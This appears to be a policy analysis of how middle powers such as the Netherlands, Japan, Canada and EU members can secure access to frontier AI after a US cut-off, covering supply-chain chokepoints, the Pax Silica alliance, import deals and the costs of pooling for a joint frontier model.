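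Open weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, so an attempt to recall Kimi K3 would almost certainly fail. The encryption precedent is much less reassuring about future models. A competent programmer could write a good encryption program from a published paper and run it on a home computer, but developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and users need dozens to run the largest ones. Governments can therefore control the hardware even if they can't control the weights.

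Encryption also keeps its value for longer than an AI model does. A bank that obtained a strong encryption program in 1999 could rely on it for many years, because attackers' computers improved too slowly to break it. A security agency that stores today's best open-weight model will face attackers with better models within months. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly argue that even export controls that eventually fail can do real harm to a country by cutting off its access to the frontier for a year or two.

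## Bargaining for access and pooling between countries

A downloaded model falls behind within months, so a country that wants the newest AI needs a foreign company to keep supplying it. A few countries have a lot of leverage because nobody can make advanced AI chips without them. Others can offer data centre sites or paying customers, or pool their resources.

### Chokepoints outside the United States

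The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make nearly all the leading AI processors. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside each processor and feeds it data. Japanese companies supply more than half of the world's silicon wafers and nearly all the photoresists (light-sensitive coatings) that EUV machines print on.

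No country has yet used these positions against AI companies. The timings below are rough inferences from how long production takes and how long supplies keep.

| Country | What it could withhold | When AI companies would feel it | Cost to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines, spare parts and servicing | A year or more for new machines, but months if ASML stopped servicing old ones | Its most valuable company loses its main customers |
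| Taiwan | Finished processors | Weeks to a few months | Its main industry stops, and it angers the country it relies on for defence |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Weeks to a few months, as stocks run out | It puts more than a fifth of its exports at risk, and the American company Micron gains customers |
| Japan | Photoresists and wafers | Months, since photoresists don't keep for long | It loses sales, and chipmakers look for other suppliers |

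None of these cuts would switch off a model. Suppose an AI company has a million chips and plans to add a million more over a year. If supplies stop for three months, it ends the year with 1.75 million chips instead of 2 million. That would hurt the company, but it could keep serving customers throughout. The US government, by contrast, cut the world off from Fable 5 in an afternoon.

A Dutch cut in EUV exports would also hurt Asian chipmakers first, because ASML sells them most of its EUV machines. To retaliate against an American AI ban, the Dutch government would have to punish TSMC and wait for the shortage to reach Nvidia. The United States could respond sooner, because an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the machines' light sources.

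In 2019, Japan tightened export controls on three chipmaking chemicals during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour. Korean factories kept running by drawing on stocks, buying from other suppliers and importing under licences that Japan continued to grant. Korean companies then developed substitutes, and some Japanese producers lost much of their business in South Korea. Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

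Brookings advises middle powers against using such positions to apply pressure, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It prefers making the mutual dependence more visible, to give all sides a reason for restraint. Leicht wants middle powers to negotiate jointly and to use their bottlenecks aggressively.

Both views rely on a threat, because mutual dependence restrains Washington only if American officials think the Dutch or the Koreans might withhold supplies. In the Brookings view the threat is unspoken, and it probably should stay that way, since an open threat gives the United States a reason to pay for replacements. A country could instead use its position to bargain before any dispute, for example by promising steady supplies of memory in return for written terms on access to models.

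### Four strategies

One of the four strategies in Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) is based on a chokepoint.

| Strategy | What the country does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Becomes indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain | The Netherlands, Taiwan | It has to guess which part will still matter, and keep control of it |
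| Align | Commits to one superpower's technology | The UAE | The superpower may change its policy |
| Share | Pools money, rules and bargaining power with other countries | The EU | Members have to trust one another and enforce discipline |
| Hedge | Combines several foreign suppliers with some systems of its own | Japan, Singapore | It needs a lot of expertise, and every supplier may become suspicious |

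Chatham House cites DeepMind as a warning about specialising. Google bought the British company in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss, though at the time it looked like a sign of confidence in British AI. It recommends that governments be able to block such sales.

Countries can combine these strategies. Japan specialises in chip materials, hedges between foreign and domestic models, and has joined an American-led alliance. Chatham House says none of the four strategies guarantees full sovereignty.

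### What to put in an import deal

Leicht thinks most middle powers should import frontier AI under long-term agreements, and he distinguishes three risks in relying on a supplier. It could overcharge them, like an ordinary software company. It could ration supply, as OPEC's oil producers do. Or it could cut them off, as Russia did with gas.

| Risk | What might happen to the labour ministry | What Leicht recommends |
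|---|---|---|
| Overcharging | Its supplier doubles the price or offers a weaker model | Contracts and software that let it change models |
| Rationing | Its requests wait while the supplier uses its chips for something else | Capacity from several companies and places, including some at home |
| Cut-off | The model stops answering | Secure domestic systems for the most sensitive work, and a weaker model from a close ally |

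The second risk is more serious for AI than for most software, because every answer takes computing power and nobody can stockpile answers. This risk is already real. According to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, when Anthropic told the US government that it planned to give more organisations access to Mythos, the government intervened, citing limited computing power as well as security.

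Leicht calls his main proposal "compute for access". The buyer country helps an AI company get data centres running quickly, and in return the company guarantees capacity for the government and sets terms on which local businesses can buy. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he adds that the country should demand access parity, meaning that any model sold in the United States is also sold in the buyer country.

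Getting power quickly matters more to these companies than energy prices or tax breaks, according to a financial model of data centres by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt centre in the United States more than $500 million over its lifetime. Paying an extra $50 per megawatt-hour for electricity would take more than eleven years to cost the centre as much. A country with high energy prices could therefore still make an attractive offer if it could approve a site and connect it to the grid quickly.

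Leicht would have countries sign these deals with companies instead of Washington, since disputes over other matters can easily derail agreements between governments. He thinks the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States came closest to what he wants, but it stalled. A company with billions invested in a country also has a reason to lobby against cutting that country off, as in the UAE.

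### The case against building, and for adoption

Leicht thinks it is a mistake for middle powers to build their own frontier models. Their most ambitious projects aim for the computing capacity that the United States had a year earlier, and the leaders keep advancing. He worries even more about a national champion that does fairly well. A government that has put a few hundred million into such a company can always tell itself that the project needs another year, and so delay negotiating for access. It may also push its own ministries and firms to use the champion's weaker product. Leicht gives the example of French civil servants who spend the first five minutes of every meeting trying to log in to a domestic version of Zoom, then give up and phone each other.

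That is a good argument against protecting a champion, but it is weaker against having one at all. A fallback is useful even if nobody uses it much in normal times, and Leicht himself suggests that European allies could share the cost of keeping Mistral as a fallback.

In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, argue that middle powers should instead compete to be the best at putting frontier AI to use. These countries have working bureaucracies and industries for AI to improve, which the poorest countries lack, and they don't have to spend their money on a race to build it, as the great powers do. A country that halved the time its hospitals took to diagnose cancer would benefit no matter who had trained the model.

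The argument depends on a steady supply of frontier AI. Leicht and Ball list this first among the unsolved problems, asking what contracts, technology and institutions could "durably guarantee" access. They also ask how governments will support their citizens when income moves from workers to owners of capital, and from the countries that use AI to the countries that build it. Even a country that adopts AI faster than others could lose much of its tax base this way.

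### What a promise is worth in a crisis

Allied customers had no contractual remedy in June, and better contracts would have been only a limited help. If the US government forbids a company to serve France, a French customer can't expect an American court to order the company to break American law, and many contracts excuse the supplier in that situation anyway. Access parity wouldn't have restored Fable 5, since Americans had lost it too. It would have mattered more for Mythos 5, which American organisations got back first, but Anthropic couldn't have honoured it without the US government's permission.

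A contract can still settle what happens after a cut-off. It could give the customer a refund and months of help with moving to another model. It could also transfer control of the company's local data centre to the host government as soon as service stops for any reason. The government could then run open-weight models there without seizing the building. The United States might still object, because its export rules would continue to apply to the chips after the transfer, but the host country would have working hardware on the first day of the dispute.

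Leicht's own confidence in the deterrent fell during 2026. Before the June cut-off, he described cutting off allies as a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business. In *The Moonshot* (2026), written just afterwards, he says the effects on allies "weren't even seriously considered". Import deals are designed to deter a government that weighs the consequences of a cut-off, so they do much less against one that isn't thinking about its allies.

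### Pax Silica

A country might therefore want a promise from the American government as well as from a company. The obvious place to seek one is Pax Silica, the American-led alliance to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to models.

Pax Silica began in December 2025 with the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. The Netherlands, home to the chip-equipment maker ASML, did not sign at first, as Science|Business noted in *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica* lists the Netherlands among the signatories by June and says that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama joined that month. Taiwan has endorsed the principles in a separate statement but has not formally signed. The National's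 *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) counts 24 members and describes a planned "Pax Pass", which would speed members' AI goods through Panama.

The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, although France had initially opposed joining. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says that the alliance will strengthen supply chains and create opportunities for European business. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) complains that the European Parliament held no debate before governments authorised the signature, and that nobody published an assessment of its effects.

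In August Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI. According to the Jerusalem Post, the draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The apparent target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had launched in July with 29 members. A month later it had 38. Kazakhstan had joined both.

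The draft was undated, and The Next Web reported later in August that the State Department still had not sent it. Even as a draft, it is awkward for countries that want to pool their resources. Brookings points out that the draft never mentions China, so American officials could apply its wording to a joint European and Japanese AI project.

On 15 November the United States and nine other members of the alliance, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and the UAE, took a more modest next step by signing the San Francisco Declaration. The text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits them to protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and proposes five working groups. Neither the EU nor the Netherlands signed it.

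In the declaration, the signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but none of them promises to supply chips or models. If Washington repeated its June order, Japan could do little more than complain that this was against the spirit of the declaration. Middle powers may find more use for the passage in which the signatories agree that resilience comes from reducing excessive dependencies and building trusted capabilities across the participants. If Washington accused a government of duplicating Pax Silica, that government could cite the passage in its defence.

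Smaller countries mostly offer land and minerals to Pax Silica. The Philippines expects to sign a framework agreement before the end of 2026 and proposes an industrial centre of about 1,600 hectares for electronics manufacturing. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) reports fears that the project will displace farming and fishing communities. The people harmed by such a bargain may not be the ones who gain from better access to AI.

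### The Galileo precedent

European countries have pooled their money before to stop depending on an American technology. The US armed forces run GPS, the satellite navigation system, and until 2000 they deliberately made its civilian signal less accurate. European governments feared that the US could degrade or withdraw the signal in a crisis, and around the turn of the century they decided to build their own system, Galileo.

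Galileo was expected to cost a little over €3 billion, with private investors paying most of it, and to open in 2008. The investors couldn't agree on who would bear the risks, and in 2007 the EU took over the whole bill. Member states also argued over the ground stations. Germany and Italy were to have the control centres, and Spain objected until it was promised a facility too. The Pentagon opposed the project, and in 2004 the EU agreed to change Galileo's signal so that American forces could jam it without jamming their own.

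Galileo began service in December 2016, eight years late and at a cost of roughly €10 billion. It is more accurate than the standard GPS signal, and billions of phones use both. When it failed for about a week in 2019, hardly anyone noticed, because their phones kept using GPS. The EU also relied on a foreign supplier in 2024, when SpaceX launched four Galileo satellites because the EU's own new rocket was late. SpaceX can't take those satellites back, just as Nvidia can't take back chips it has sold.

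AI is a harder problem because the leading models keep improving. An accurate position was as useful in 2016 as in 2008, so Galileo's delay was embarrassing but did not make it useless. If training costs grow at the lower of Epoch AI's two estimated rates, a joint AI project that was only two years late would have to compete with a model costing nearly six times as much as the one it had planned to match. Galileo does need new satellites as old ones wear out, but it does not need a far more expensive system every year.

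Europe's position is somewhat safer with AI than it was with GPS, because American AI companies would lose customers in a cut-off and would lobby against it. GPS is free, so the US government would lose no revenue if it switched the signal off for Europeans. But Galileo never had to support itself through sales, whereas a joint AI developer would have to compete with OpenAI and Google for customers or depend on governments indefinitely.

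### Shared training and joint purchasing

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share what needs scale, such as major training runs, computing power, testing and some datasets. Each country's companies and ministries would build their own applications on top. The partners would concentrate on AI for machines, in places such as hospitals, power grids and ports, where the operator's nationality may matter more than price. Brookings suggests starting with a joint project around Noetra, Japan's existing consortium.

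Governments would be customers as well as funders, committing a fixed share of their purchases in certain categories to suppliers from member countries. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services. One per cent of that is €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for the EU's gigafactories over the whole programme. Most public spending goes on things like roads and medicines, so even 1 per cent would be ambitious. But banks lend more readily against signed orders, and a robot working in a hospital collects data that its developer can use.

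International trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers, but Brookings wants members to use the rules' security exceptions. It estimates that a credible effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and admits that existing European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. A new European bond could cover some of the gap, but changing the EU's budget requires unanimity.

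Leicht's *The Moonshot* is more ambitious. He argues that if frontier AI proves decisive and the United States proves unreliable, the only real protection for other countries is a frontier model of their own, which only a coalition could afford. He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
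| Keeping voters and host regions on side, for instance with help on power bills | $80 billion |
| Staff, including up to $8 million a year each for senior researchers | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies, or the useful parts of them | $25 billion |
| Supercomputers and rented chips until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help write the code | $3 billion |

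Leicht warns that he isn't a hardware expert and that his figures could be a long way off. His largest figure seems reasonable. At the prices Bernstein's estimate implies, 3 million chips and their buildings would cost about $246 billion, and Leicht adds a premium because the builders would be inexperienced and in a hurry.

He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. Spending $125 billion a year would take roughly half a per cent of their combined output, which rich countries can afford in an emergency. But he doubts that any finance ministry would pay its share for a speculative project with no clear customers. He expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

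Leicht also says that anything less ambitious would be pointless against this danger, because a model months behind the frontier wouldn't help if the frontier were decisive. In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls the essay the best thing written on the subject but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing. That worry seems right, because a hospital that loses its American model needs something that can write discharge letters, whether or not a decisive model exists elsewhere.

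### What countries have signed

The actual agreements are much smaller, and Canada is responsible for most of them. On 30 October 2026 it said it had joined the EU's supercomputing partnership, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. Canadian researchers and businesses can now apply for time on Jupiter, the German supercomputer. Canada and the EU also plan a data cable across the Atlantic, since about 80 per cent of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States. The deal gives Canada access to excellent machines, but Jupiter has less than 1 per cent of the chips that Leicht thinks a frontier project needs.

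Canada and Germany are also linked through Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that signed a merger agreement in September with the German developer Aleph Alpha, subject to regulatory approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). In late October Canada said it would invest up to C$1.6 billion (around US$1.2 billion) in Cohere. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* reports that the money will come in stages, and that Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there and commit C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure by 2030. The full amount would have paid for less than two weeks of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter. The other investors include Nvidia.

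The Canadian AI minister's visit to Berlin that ended in early November also focused on AI sovereignty, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026). Later that month Canada, Japan, Norway and the Netherlands endorsed a French-led declaration on AI safety, together with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised to share warnings of serious incidents, but the declaration is voluntary, as Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* notes. The declaration does not mention sharing chips or models. Brookings' plan for joint training runs and binding purchases remains a proposal.

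### Why pooling is hard

Each country would prefer the others to pay. Suppose ten countries could build a frontier model for $500 billion, or $50 billion each, and having a friendly supplier would be worth $80 billion to each. All ten would gain by joining, but a country that expects the other nine to go ahead can save $50 billion by staying out and buying access later. If four countries reason this way, the remaining six have to pay about $83 billion each, which is more than the model is worth to them, and the project collapses.

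Brookings would therefore tie access to contributions, and Leicht would make members irrevocably commit most of their money at the start. Both ideas would help, but a project that needs revenue will have an incentive to sell to outsiders. Better terms for outsiders would give countries less reason to join, and publishing the weights would remove that reason entirely.

Countries that pool their resources also have to agree on where to build. Brookings describes EU members competing over who hosts the computers, whose company leads and who gets the jobs. Leicht would spread the project across several cities and countries, which might satisfy the politicians but could slow training. SK Telecom lost much of its chips' speed to network traffic within a single cluster, and links between countries are far slower. A coalition could put its largest training site in one country and spread offices and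 smaller data centres around the others, but those countries would still have to accept not hosting the largest site.

A coalition that built its own model to escape American control would still have to buy 3 million chips from Nvidia, an American company, under licences that Washington could refuse. Leicht hopes that Nvidia would lobby for the sale, since it likes having many customers. If this failed, the coalition would threaten to withhold lithography machines and other supplies until the chips arrived. He calls this a coercion shield and admits that it is a highly risky bet. It would also need Dutch and preferably Korean support, although he doubts that South Korea would reliably join. Brookings prefers milder precautions, such as stockpiling chips and supporting other manufacturers, but concedes that these wouldn't close the gap at the frontier.

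The United States could also retaliate outside AI. Leicht mentions tariffs, reduced intelligence sharing and less help for Ukraine, and says no AI policy, however clever, can deal with that. Washington could make generous offers to individual members too. If it promised Britain new data centres and an exemption from export controls, a British government might reasonably prefer that to a share in a project that could fail.

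Countries could pool more cheaply, and avoid most of these problems, by agreeing to lend each other computing power in an emergency to run open-weight models or Mistral's. If Washington cut off only Denmark, ten partners could each cover a tenth of what Danish hospitals and ministries needed, so a threat against Denmark alone would lose much of its force. The arrangement would fail in a general cut-off like the one in June, because every partner would need its spare capacity at once. Each country would still have to keep enough chips at home to run its most important services.
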